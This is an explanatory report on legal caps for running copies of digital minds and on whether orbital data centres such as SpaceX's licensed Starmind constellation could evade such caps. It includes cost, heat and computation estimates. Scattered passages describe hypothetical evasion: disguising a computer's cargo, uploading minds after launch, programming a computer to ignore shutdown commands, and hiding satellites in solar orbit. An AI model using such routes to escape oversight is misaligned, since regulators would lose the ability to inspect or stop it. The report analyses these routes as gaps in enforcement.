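# Computing in space and limits on the number of running digital minds

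## Caps on running copies and what puts a computer out of reach

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have interests that matter morally, as those of people and many animals do. It could be an AI system or an emulation of a human brain, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. A running copy is an instance of a digital mind that a computer is executing. A stored copy is a file that contains the mind but is not being executed. A population cap would be a legal limit on how many copies may run at once, either of one mind or across a whole society.

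No country caps how many copies of a digital mind may run, and none recognises digital minds in law. It is uncertain whether any exist yet. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report from the research group Rethink Priorities, calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 when the first computer system with subjective experience would appear. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already take the idea seriously. They knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

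Some survey respondents expected that a few digital minds would run in space, where there is plenty of energy and few regulators. Companies are now planning data centres in orbit for ordinary commercial reasons. If a society capped the number of running copies, anyone who wanted more than the law allowed would have a motive to use such data centres, and the cap would be only as effective as the society's ability to enforce it there.

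### Why copying changes population questions

Human populations grow slowly because a child takes nine months to be born and many years to become an adult. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that exact copies of software are easy to make once there is hardware to run them. A new copy of a digital mind needs a processor and electricity, can start within minutes, and knows everything the original knew. Growth that would take humans several centuries could therefore take digital minds a fraction of one human lifetime.

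The supply of hardware would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people will keep building computers for digital minds as long as the minds earn enough to pay for them, which could push wages down towards the cost of keeping a copy running. Shiller estimates the demand for digital minds as companions, assistants or workers. His median is about 5 million in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, with an upper estimate for 2035 of around 20 billion. Because the spread is so wide, these figures are better read as a range of possibilities than as a forecast. Still, Shiller thinks consumer interest will limit the number before a shortage of computing power does. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought copying could become the main way of making digital minds unless regulation prevented it.

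The best-known case for regulation comes from the same two Oxford philosophers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give three reasons why societies would need to regulate how digital minds reproduce:

- If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote.
- A universal safety net, such as a basic income, would soon run out of money if the number of recipients could grow without limit.
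- Firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel, so without regulation they could create minds whose lives are not adequately good.

Their earlier paper illustrates the second reason with an example in which people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Human societies would surely restrict births in that case, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that similar restrictions on digital minds may be acceptable.

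Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could create, imprison or mistreat such a mind inside a machine without anyone outside noticing. Taken literally, this covers satellites as well as office servers. They also expect the overwhelming majority of future resources and populations, even within the Solar System, to lie beyond Earth, and they want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement on which space law is based. Their proposals do not explain how a government would govern a computer it could not visit.

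### Why caps are disputed

Bostrom and Shulman call their propositions tentative, and they thought it premature to ask governments for regulation. They also prefer multilateral rules, because a conscientious country that restricted only itself might fall behind the others. The same worry applies to a cap on running copies, since copies could move to a country without one.

A cap is also only one possible remedy, and Shulman and Bostrom mention others. A creator could post a bond large enough to meet the needs of each new mind, which would protect the safety net without setting a maximum number of minds. Or a creator could have to share a single vote with all their copies, which would protect elections even if copies multiplied freely. Anyone who favours a cap has to show that these milder measures would fail.

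Caps also face moral objections. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the same restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans. Many people also believe that creating good new lives is valuable in itself. On that view, a cap could prevent an immense number of happy lives, which might be among the worst possible losses for the future. Others think that morality concerns the people who exist and gives no reason to add more, in which case a cap does little harm.

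Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium on creating any digital minds until 2040, which would be stricter than a cap. Opinion was mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the delay would mean the first digital minds arrived in a more dangerous situation.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response on the forum LessWrong, finds some of the propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and likens them to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings that its concepts do not fit. A cap on copies is open to the same complaint, because it assumes that digital minds come in countable units.

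### What a cap would count

A legislature would have to choose what to limit. It could cap the number of running copies of each mind, the total number of running copies of all minds, or the total computation that digital minds use.

The last option differs from a headcount because digital minds can run at different speeds. Subjective time is the time a mind experiences, and the speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds per second of clock time. A mind with a speed-up factor of 200 experiences 200 days in one day of clock time. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human ones.

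Suppose one unit of computation runs one copy at human speed. A country has 9,000 copies running at human speed, and 90 of them are copies of a mind named Ada. The law allows 100 copies of any one mind, 10,000 copies in total and 10,000 units of computation. A company then launches a satellite with 2,000 units of capacity. Whether the company breaks the law depends on what it runs on the satellite.

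| What the satellite runs | Copies of Ada | All copies | Units in use | Cap it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of Ada at human speed | 110 | 9,020 | 9,020 | Copies per mind |
| 1,500 different minds at a tenth of human speed | 90 | 10,500 | 9,150 | All copies |
| 10 different minds at 200 times human speed | 90 | 9,010 | 11,000 | Total computation |

The hardware is identical in all three rows, and the company could switch from one row to another by sending the satellite new software. A regulator who knew the satellite's exact design and power supply would still not know which cap, if any, the satellite was breaking.

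The choice of cap should follow from its purpose. Election results depend on the number of voters, so a headcount is the natural measure there. The cost of running minds depends on computation, so the third kind of cap better suits a strained welfare budget. A cap per mind would stop one rich person from becoming a voting bloc, but people could evade it by altering each copy slightly and registering it as somebody new. None of the three does much to prevent bad lives. Ten minds in constant misery would satisfy every limit in the table, so preventing that would require rules about how owners treat their digital minds.

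Copies are harder to count than the table implies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or many and find no settled answer. They focus on who should be liable when an agent does harm and set consciousness aside, but a census of digital minds would face the same difficulties. A single conversation with a current AI system can move between chips in several data centres. Copies can branch, with each keeping different parts of the original's memories, and an agent can change piece by piece until nothing of the original remains.

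Hardware does not settle how to count digital minds either. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations for a hundred different virtual companions. An inspector could correctly count either one running program or a hundred companions. Shiller counts companions because he wants to know how many individuals users would meet, but a legislator who cared about suffering might need a different unit. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

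Under a cap on computation, regulators would not have to decide where one mind ends and the next begins. But from outside, an operation that helps run a mind looks like one that helps forecast the weather. Regulators would have to know what each machine was computing or limit all large-scale computing, much of which has nothing to do with minds.

### Five powers that make up reach

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay from the Cold Takes blog, argues that digital people could live anywhere that computers can run, and that a server might one day be light-years from anyone who wanted to alter or destroy it. Light-years are an extreme case. A government can lose control of a computer much closer to home, and it can lose some kinds of control while keeping others. For that reason it helps to treat "reach" as five separate powers:

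- Permission: the government can refuse to let someone launch or operate the computer in the first place.
- Jurisdiction: the government has legal authority over the computer and its operator, so that its orders bind them and its courts can punish them.
- Detection: the government knows that the computer exists and where it is.
- Inspection: the government knows what the computer is running, including how many copies and at what speed.
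- Stopping: the government can end the computation, whether by a command, by cutting off something the computer needs, or by force.

Each can exist without the others. For example, police have jurisdiction over an illegal server in a basement in their own city, but they cannot act until they find it. They may also know exactly where a foreign military data centre is but have no authority over it.

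Suppose a company in a country with a cap builds three computers, each loaded with more copies than the law allows. One is in low Earth orbit, at an altitude of 550 kilometres. Another is on the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away. The third orbits Jupiter, which is always at least about 590 million kilometres from Earth.

All three computers have to leave from a launch site on Earth, and a government that controls the site can refuse the one bound for Jupiter as easily as the one bound for low orbit. But it can refuse only before the launch. If the company describes its cargo as a weather computer and sends up the minds by radio a year later, the government will already have approved the launch. And if machines near Jupiter ever build more computers from local materials, nobody will need a launch licence for those.

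Jurisdiction also holds up surprisingly well far from Earth, at least on paper. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, in orbit or on another world. The company would be breaking the same law near Jupiter as in low orbit. It could avoid that jurisdiction by choosing a different country, and it could do so without sending anything beyond low orbit.

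Computers in space are harder to detect the farther away they are. Military radars routinely track objects in low orbit only about ten centimetres across. A computer on the Moon is harder to find, particularly on the far side, which no telescope on Earth can see. The smallest known moons of Jupiter are about a kilometre wide, so a much smaller machine there that sent no radio signals could easily escape notice. A government that had watched the launch would know that something had gone to Jupiter, but it might not know what became of it.

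Inspection is the weakest of the five, and it fails even for nearby computers. A radar image of the satellite in low orbit shows its size and shape, but not whether its processors are running ten minds, a thousand or none. The same is true of a locked data centre on the ground, although there an inspector can get a warrant and walk in. Without the operator's help, an inspector cannot tell what the computers in low orbit, on the Moon or near Jupiter are running.

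The three computers differ most in how hard they are to stop. China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed one of their own satellites in low orbit, so the means exist there, though using them creates debris. No state has demonstrated a weapon that works at the distance of the Moon, but a spacecraft can get there in a few days. NASA's Juno probe took almost five years to reach Jupiter, and even a radio command to shut down takes between 33 and 54 minutes to arrive. By then the computer may be running many more copies than when the government sent the order, and its operator may have programmed it to ignore such orders.

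The government's most practical tool against the computer near Jupiter may therefore be its jurisdiction over the company. It can fine the firm, seize its assets and prosecute its managers, as long as the managers and assets remain within its borders. If the managers have left, or if the copies run the operation, a court could still declare the computer illegal, but it would have nobody on Earth to punish.

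## Orbital data centres: what is planned, licensed and flying

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites used mainly for computing, powered by sunlight and cooled by radiating heat into space. By late 2026 a few satellites with AI chips had reached orbit, and companies had asked the United States for permission to launch more than 1.2 million others. Those in orbit so far are experiments, and together they probably have less computing power than one modest server room on the ground.

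### Computers already in orbit

Starcloud, a start-up in Washington State, launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025. It weighs about 60 kilograms and carries one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousand on the ground. Starcloud says the satellite has answered questions with Google's language model Gemma and has trained a much smaller model on the works of Shakespeare. The company expected the satellite to fall back into the atmosphere after about eleven months, so it may already have burned up.

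China had a larger group of computers in orbit before that. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, and the company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body constellation, which they want to expand to 2,800. They say the 12 can together do 5 quadrillion operations a second, which on paper is about as many as two or three H100s can do. The satellites launched with a model for analysing images of the Earth, and Zhejiang Lab has since reported running about ten models in orbit. ADA Space says that in November 2025 it sent up Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the satellites answered questions from the ground within two minutes.

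Qwen3 reached orbit about six months after the hardware did. The imaginary company with the "weather computer" also uploaded its model after launch, but ADA Space had nothing to hide and no cap to evade.

Google announced Project Suncatcher, a study of computing in orbit, in November 2025 and planned to fly prototypes by early 2027. Tom's Hardware, in *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*, reports that a test craft launched in October 2026 with four of Google's AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power. It also reports that China launched a satellite named Supercomputing-1 in September. Axiom Space, a Texas company, had put two small computing nodes into orbit in January aboard relay satellites owned by the Canadian firm Kepler.

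Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company working on data storage, sent an 8-terabyte drive towards the Moon on a commercial lander in February 2025. The lander tipped over on arrival and ran out of power within about a day. Lonestar says its equipment worked during the flight, and it plans to place storage spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon from 2027. Such a drive could hold about 500 copies of a model like the one on the Three-Body satellites, and a cap on running copies would not apply to them while they were only stored.

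### Applications for much larger fleets

An American company needs a licence to operate satellites from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates their radio links. In March, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr (2026), said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the agency's satellite staff were now receiving quite different kinds of application. He listed plans for orbital data centres from SpaceX, Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin. The start-up Orbital has since asked to operate 100,000 satellites.

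| Applicant | Satellites requested | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | Approved with conditions |
| Orbital | 100,000 | Awaiting a decision |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | Awaiting a decision |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | Awaiting a decision |

These numbers are maximums that the companies chose themselves. Starcloud has flown one satellite and asked for 88,000, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects to launch its second in 2027. Only about 16,000 working satellites of all kinds are in orbit today. A large request costs little to make. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2026, applicants like SpaceX no longer have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to build their systems. Carr said the FCC wanted rules that would let companies operate "at the scale of hundreds of thousands of satellites".

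### SpaceX's application and its opponents

SpaceX filed its application for orbital data centres with the FCC on 30 January 2026. *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (FCC, 2026) describes a system of up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. Some would stay within 30 degrees of the equator, and others would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which cross each latitude at the same local time every day and can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight.

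The satellites would pass data by laser to one another and to SpaceX's existing Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to ground stations. SpaceX wanted radio mainly for controlling the satellites and as a backup. It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines and bond, and to consider its request for radio frequencies without first inviting rivals to compete for them. The company later named the system Starmind.

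Three organisations formally petitioned the FCC to refuse the application: Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat, and the American Astronomical Society. Their concerns included "collision risk, disposal failures, and casualty risk", according to the FCC order quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. Casualty risk is the chance that pieces of a falling satellite will survive re-entry and hit someone.

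Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, also argued that the plan was not serious. Crisolago, in *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*, reports that the company called the application "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and calculated that launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years. That implies about 4,500 satellites a year, and SpaceX hopes to launch far more with Starship, its new reusable rocket. Amazon also objected that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around satellites that might never exist, which is a problem regardless of Amazon's obvious commercial motive. Carr replied on X that Amazon should worry about its own network, which was about to miss a deployment deadline by roughly 1,000 satellites.

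The astronomers objected to the satellites themselves. *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*, a CNN report by Ziady, quotes the Society's warning that they would be "extremely bright objects" and would stay visible for longer during the night. The Society also expected the satellites' radio emissions and waste heat to disturb sensitive instruments, and the large number of launches and re-entries to pollute the atmosphere. Environmental groups also objected. One of them, CSE, was still contesting SpaceX's arguments in September, in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026), and has also commented on a plan from another company, Cowboy Space Corporation.

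In March, SpaceX answered its critics in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that demand for AI computing is surging and that satellites can meet it with "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling". It promised to release satellites at low altitude and raise them only after checking that they worked, so that any faulty ones would soon fall out of orbit. It also submitted results from high-speed impact tests. According to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, SpaceX concluded that the light, flexible solar panels would produce little debris in a collision, but that dense parts such as batteries, electronics and engines would be more dangerous.

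### What the FCC approved

The FCC's Space Bureau granted the application on 25 November 2026, in order DA 26-1273, and denied all three petitions. *Starmind* (Canales 2026), a briefing for the satellite industry, notes that the FCC called the approval the first United States authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space. It covers up to a million satellites in six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres.

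SpaceX did not get the exemption from deadlines it requested. *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists four deadlines and reports that missing them would invalidate the authorisation. The last column of the table below shows how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites to just meet each deadline in turn.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Satellites added per year since the last deadline |
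|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | n/a |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The licence lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working properly. If SpaceX waited until the 2033 deadline to launch that satellite, the licence would run until about 2048.

The condition on debris may matter sooner. Below 600 kilometres, the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan to let dead satellites burn up in the atmosphere. For higher orbits, SpaceX had asked to leave some dead satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC put off a decision on this because it did not have enough information. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and submit a final debris plan before it can use the higher orbits. iXBT describes a narrower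 condition that applies only to satellites SpaceX does not intend to burn up.

Either way, the condition affects nearly the whole project. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) places four of the six shells above the 600-kilometre line, and iXBT reports that SpaceX has assigned 998,240 satellites to those four. That leaves only about 1,760 satellites below the line. Unless SpaceX changes this layout, it will have to satisfy the FCC about debris before it can approach the 100,000 satellites due by 2035.

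How operators dispose of satellites also matters for a population cap. A satellite that burns up in the atmosphere can't compute, but one moved into orbit around the Sun could keep computing for as long as its panels and processors worked, and it would be much harder to find than one in Earth orbit.

The remaining conditions mostly concern radio use and satellite traffic. TechRadar reports in *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* that the FCC approved particular frequencies for backup links and emergency control, and that SpaceX must coordinate with federal agencies before using some of them. SpaceX must also report close approaches between its satellites and other objects to the FCC every six months, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*. That article's headline confuses SpaceX with another operator,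 but its text describes the order in some detail.

None of these accounts mentions a condition on what the satellites compute, or a requirement that SpaceX tell the FCC which programs are running, how many copies there are or who the customers are. The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review, said that the commercial prospects were not for it to judge, and dismissed concerns about "topics over which the Commission has no authority". Tim Whitehouse, who heads Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, called it "reckless" to approve the satellites without a review. An agency that took such a narrow view of its powers over pollution would be unlikely to claim authority over software. SpaceX could run digital minds on Starmind and meet every reported condition without telling the FCC about the minds.

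### The first satellite

SpaceX has shown a design for its first computing satellite, AI1. Its computers would use 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 120 times the solar power available to Google's test craft. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that AI1 has a span of 70 to 75 metres, wider than a Boeing 747, with solar panels that can produce up to 250 kilowatts and a radiator of 110 square metres. SpaceX's illustration shows two large solar arrays extending from a central radiator.

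According to Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, AI1 would follow a dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that stays above the line between day and night. The first satellites would fly just below several Canadian ones. These figures describe a design that SpaceX may change before launch, since it told the FCC that it would use different versions of the hardware at different altitudes.

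### Whether SpaceX will build it

SpaceX told the FCC that the satellites would bring "transformative cost and energy efficiency", but before it sold shares to the public in June 2026 it warned investors that orbital data centres relied on "unproven" technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", as Ziady reports. The warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every conceivable risk, but SpaceX also had a reason to sound optimistic to the FCC, since it was asking for a licence.

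Canales, who used to work at Viasat, predicts a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. He cites the difficulty of cooling computers in a vacuum and the cost. In four independent models, computing in orbit costs about 1.5 times as much as on Earth at best and over three times as much at worst. In April the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also named heat as a major challenge, along with collisions.

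His argument about launches is the easiest to check. SpaceX says it wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it admits "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared so far. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, 100 gigawatts would take more than 800,000 satellites, so one year's additions would use up most of SpaceX's million-satellite licence.

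Even the FCC's slower timetable looks out of reach at 145 launches a year. Starting in January 2027, SpaceX would need to launch an average of about 72,000 satellites a year to reach a million by November 2040, or almost 500 per launch. Starship is meant to carry about 100 tonnes, which allows roughly 200 kilograms per satellite. On the ground, a 120-kilowatt rack of Nvidia servers weighs more than a tonne without solar panels or a radiator. SpaceX would need many more launches, much lighter equipment or both.

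SpaceX has a record of building at a scale that others thought unlikely. It has more than 11,000 Starlink satellites in space, over two-thirds of all working satellites in orbit. In November 2026 Starship released Starlink satellites on a test flight, and the launch tower in Texas caught the returning spacecraft in its mechanical arms, although the booster had exploded the day before. According to Crisolago, SpaceX reportedly hopes to begin launching Starmind satellites in 2027, six years before the FCC's deadline for launching the first one. On 1 December, Canales still described the request for other disposal methods as deferred.

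Even a pilot fleet, which would be a failure by SpaceX's standards, could hold a lot of computing power. If the company launched only the 1,760 or so satellites that fit below 600 kilometres, and all of them matched the AI1 design, their computers would use about 210 megawatts. That is as much as a large data centre on the ground, and roughly 200,000 times the power supply of the craft Google launched in October.

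## How many minds a satellite could run, and at what cost

The number of minds a satellite could run depends on how much power its solar panels produce, how much heat its radiator can shed, how fast its chips are and how much computation each mind needs. SpaceX has published enough about its first computing satellite, AI1, to estimate the first three to within a factor of a few, but estimates of the computation that a human brain needs differ by a factor of a trillion.

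### From sunlight to chips

Near the Earth, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. According to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*, SpaceX's silicon panels turn about 250 of those watts into electricity, so a satellite needs roughly 1,000 square metres of panels to produce 250 kilowatts. Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates in its cost study *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

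Forethought assumes that cheap silicon solar cells lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. A satellite that started with 250 kilowatts would then have about 165, so an operator has to launch more panels than the chips need at first.

SpaceX plans to put one rack of Nvidia chips in each satellite. The rack, which Nvidia unveiled on 1 December, has 72 graphics processors and 36 ordinary processors and takes up a third of the space of the ground version (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). iXBT reports that it gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat. SpaceX's Starmind page listed only 120 kilowatts of computing on average and 150 at peak, so the design seems to have grown during 2026.

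### Getting rid of the heat

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. On the ground, air and water carry it away, but a satellite can only radiate it as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and the emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's heat that the surface emits at the same temperature. Because of the fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator sheds much more heat.

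A radiator in orbit also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought subtracts this to get the net heat that each square metre of panel sheds:

P_net = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴)

The first term is the heat that leaves both faces of the panel. Forethought takes ε as 0.92, the value for a standard white spacecraft paint. The second term is direct sunlight, where S is 1,366 watts per square metre and α, the fraction the paint absorbs, is 0.09. The last term is the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it emits. F, set at 0.25, accounts for how much of the panel's view the Earth fills, a is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, 30%, and T_E is the Earth's effective temperature, 253 kelvin. At 20 °C the panel radiates 770.5 watts per square metre and absorbs 137.4, for a net loss of 633.1.

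Forethought questionably applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared heat as well, though a surface that radiates infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this would subtract about another 48 watts, which makes little difference at the temperatures discussed below.

Some reports give AI1 a peak power of 250 kilowatts and a radiator of 110 square metres. Each square metre would have to shed 2,273 watts, which requires a temperature of about 117 °C by Forethought's formula. That is too hot for current chips, which automatically slow down at about 83 to 85 °C. The coolant has to be cooler than the chips, so Forethought puts the practical limit for a radiator at 40 to 60 °C. Elon Musk wants chips that run at 97 °C, but a 110-square-metre radiator at that temperature would shed only 200 kilowatts.

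The two figures probably describe different versions of the satellite. In June, TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gave the 110 square metres for a design with a peak of 150 kilowatts. In August, Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reported about 158 square metres of radiator and 210 kilowatts of solar power. In October, a SpaceX vice president, Michael Nicolls, cited 250 kilowatts per satellite, and Naked Science inferred that the radiator would have to grow to 230 square metres.

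| Version of AI1 | Peak power | Radiator | Temperature needed at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed figures | 250 kW | 110 m² | 117 °C |
| June | 150 kW | 110 m² | 73 °C |
| August | 210 kW | 158 m² | 71 °C |
| October | 275 kW | 230 m² | 63 °C |

Batteries may also explain some of the gap. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026), another iXBT report, gives 250 kilowatts as a peak that the satellite would reach with help from its batteries, and 160 to 210 as the average. The coolant and structure can absorb some heat during a short peak and release it later. At the June design's average of 120 kilowatts, the radiator would need to run at only 56 °C, within Forethought's range.

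*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a more cautious figure of 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing, or 300 square metres for a 120-kilowatt satellite. That would make the satellite larger and heavier, but it is physically possible. Heat therefore affects the price of running minds in orbit more than it limits their number.

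### From chips to running copies

AI companies measure chip speed in floating-point operations (simple calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers) per second. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that a modern 120-kilowatt rack performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ of these operations per second at the low precision that AI systems use. Nvidia's newer rack should be several times faster, but real programs rarely reach more than 40 to 70% of a machine's top speed, so van Berkel's figure is reasonable for AI1.

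Nobody knows how much computation a digital mind would need. The best-known estimates start from the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He found values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

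*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computation it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Reproducing only when each neuron fires would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Also tracking the electrical activity along each neuron's branches would take about 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry would raise that to 10²⁵.

| Calculations per second per copy | Basis | Copies on one satellite | Copies on a million satellites |
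|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low | 50,000 | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 500 | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high | 5 | 5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | Half of one | 500,000 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 1/20,000 of one | 50 |

These are copies at human speed. An operator who wanted minds that thought ten times as fast could run about a tenth as many.

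Today's language models offer a rough check on the middle of the table. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), with each copy handling 64 requests at once. If the handful is five racks, that is about a hundred conversations per rack. Counting each conversation as a separate mind, as Shiller does for virtual companions, would therefore give a number not far from the 500 in the second row.

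The 64 requests can share one copy of the model in memory. Running 500 copies of one mind on a satellite would probably be easier than running 500 different minds, since the copies could share whatever they had in common and would need separate storage only for their own memories. That makes a cap on copies per mind the easiest kind of cap to break from orbit.

The spread in these estimates matters for the imaginary country from earlier, which allows 10,000 copies in total. If a mind needs 10¹³ calculations a second, a single satellite could run 50,000 copies, five times the cap. If a mind needs 10¹⁸, the operator would need 20,000 satellites to reach 10,000 copies, which is more than all the working satellites in orbit today. A government would have to decide whether one unauthorised satellite was an emergency or a nuisance without a clear answer from engineers.

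The number of minds a satellite could run may also depend on the kind of mind. An AI system might need no more computation than Carlsmith estimates, while a faithful emulation of a particular person could need as much as Sandberg and Bostrom's higher estimates. A cap on total computation would not distinguish between them, so the same cap could allow millions of AI systems or a few emulated people.

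Better software would let satellites already in orbit run more copies of a mind. If programmers found a way to run a mind with a tenth of the computation, the operator could upload the new software and run ten times as many copies without launching anything. A regulator who limited hardware to control the number of minds would have to keep lowering the limit.

### What the satellites would cost

Forethought compares the cost of a gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit over five years, the time it expects a satellite to last. The chips cost $25.6 billion in every case. On the ground the operator also pays for buildings, cooling and electricity, and in orbit for solar panels, radiators and launches.

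Forethought puts the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram and finds that computing in orbit would cost about the same as on the ground if the price fell to around $100. Starship could reach that price if SpaceX flew each booster and each upper stage about ten times. Forethought estimates a price of about $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reused only the booster. SpaceX caught a returning upper stage in November, but it will need to refly upper stages routinely to get near $100.

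The study also allows for broken chips, because nobody can visit a satellite to replace them. Forethought assumes 9% fail each year, so a satellite that could run 500 copies at first could run about 310 after five years. To make up for this, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That may be too much, since the satellite would average about 80% of its original capacity over the five years.

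The failure rate could easily be higher. Forethought bases it on a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a chip, about 17% of the chips would fail each year and about 60% would be dead after five years. Forethought's lower figure presumably leaves out faults in other parts of the machines, but some of those would also be permanent in orbit.

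Radiation adds to the uncertainty. In tests, Google's AI chips survived about 20 times the dose that a shielded satellite at 550 kilometres would receive in five years. But between 800 and 1,000 kilometres, Forethought expects chips to start degrading within a year or two, even with some shielding. SpaceX's planned orbits reach 1,002 kilometres, though the FCC has not yet approved those above 600 kilometres. Satellites in the highest orbits may need thicker shielding or earlier replacement.

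Radiation can also change individual bits in memory. Forethought estimates that each chip would have between 0.01 and 0.1 errors a year that standard methods could not correct, or up to about seven a year for a satellite with 72 chips. A language model can recover by reloading its parameters from a clean copy. A digital mind that kept forming new memories would also need regular backups of those memories.

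Turyshev reaches a less favourable result, mainly because he expects the satellites to be heavier. He estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, while SpaceX advertises 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. He calculates that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an operator could afford to spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. SpaceX's public price for a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

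If SpaceX's satellite were as light as advertised, the same calculation would allow roughly $700 to $2,800 per kilogram. Most of the dispute is therefore about how light a satellite can be, which a few launches of AI1 should settle. Turyshev's result is also consistent with Forethought's, because a launch price of $100 per kilogram would leave an operator $150 to $900 per kilogram to build the satellite.

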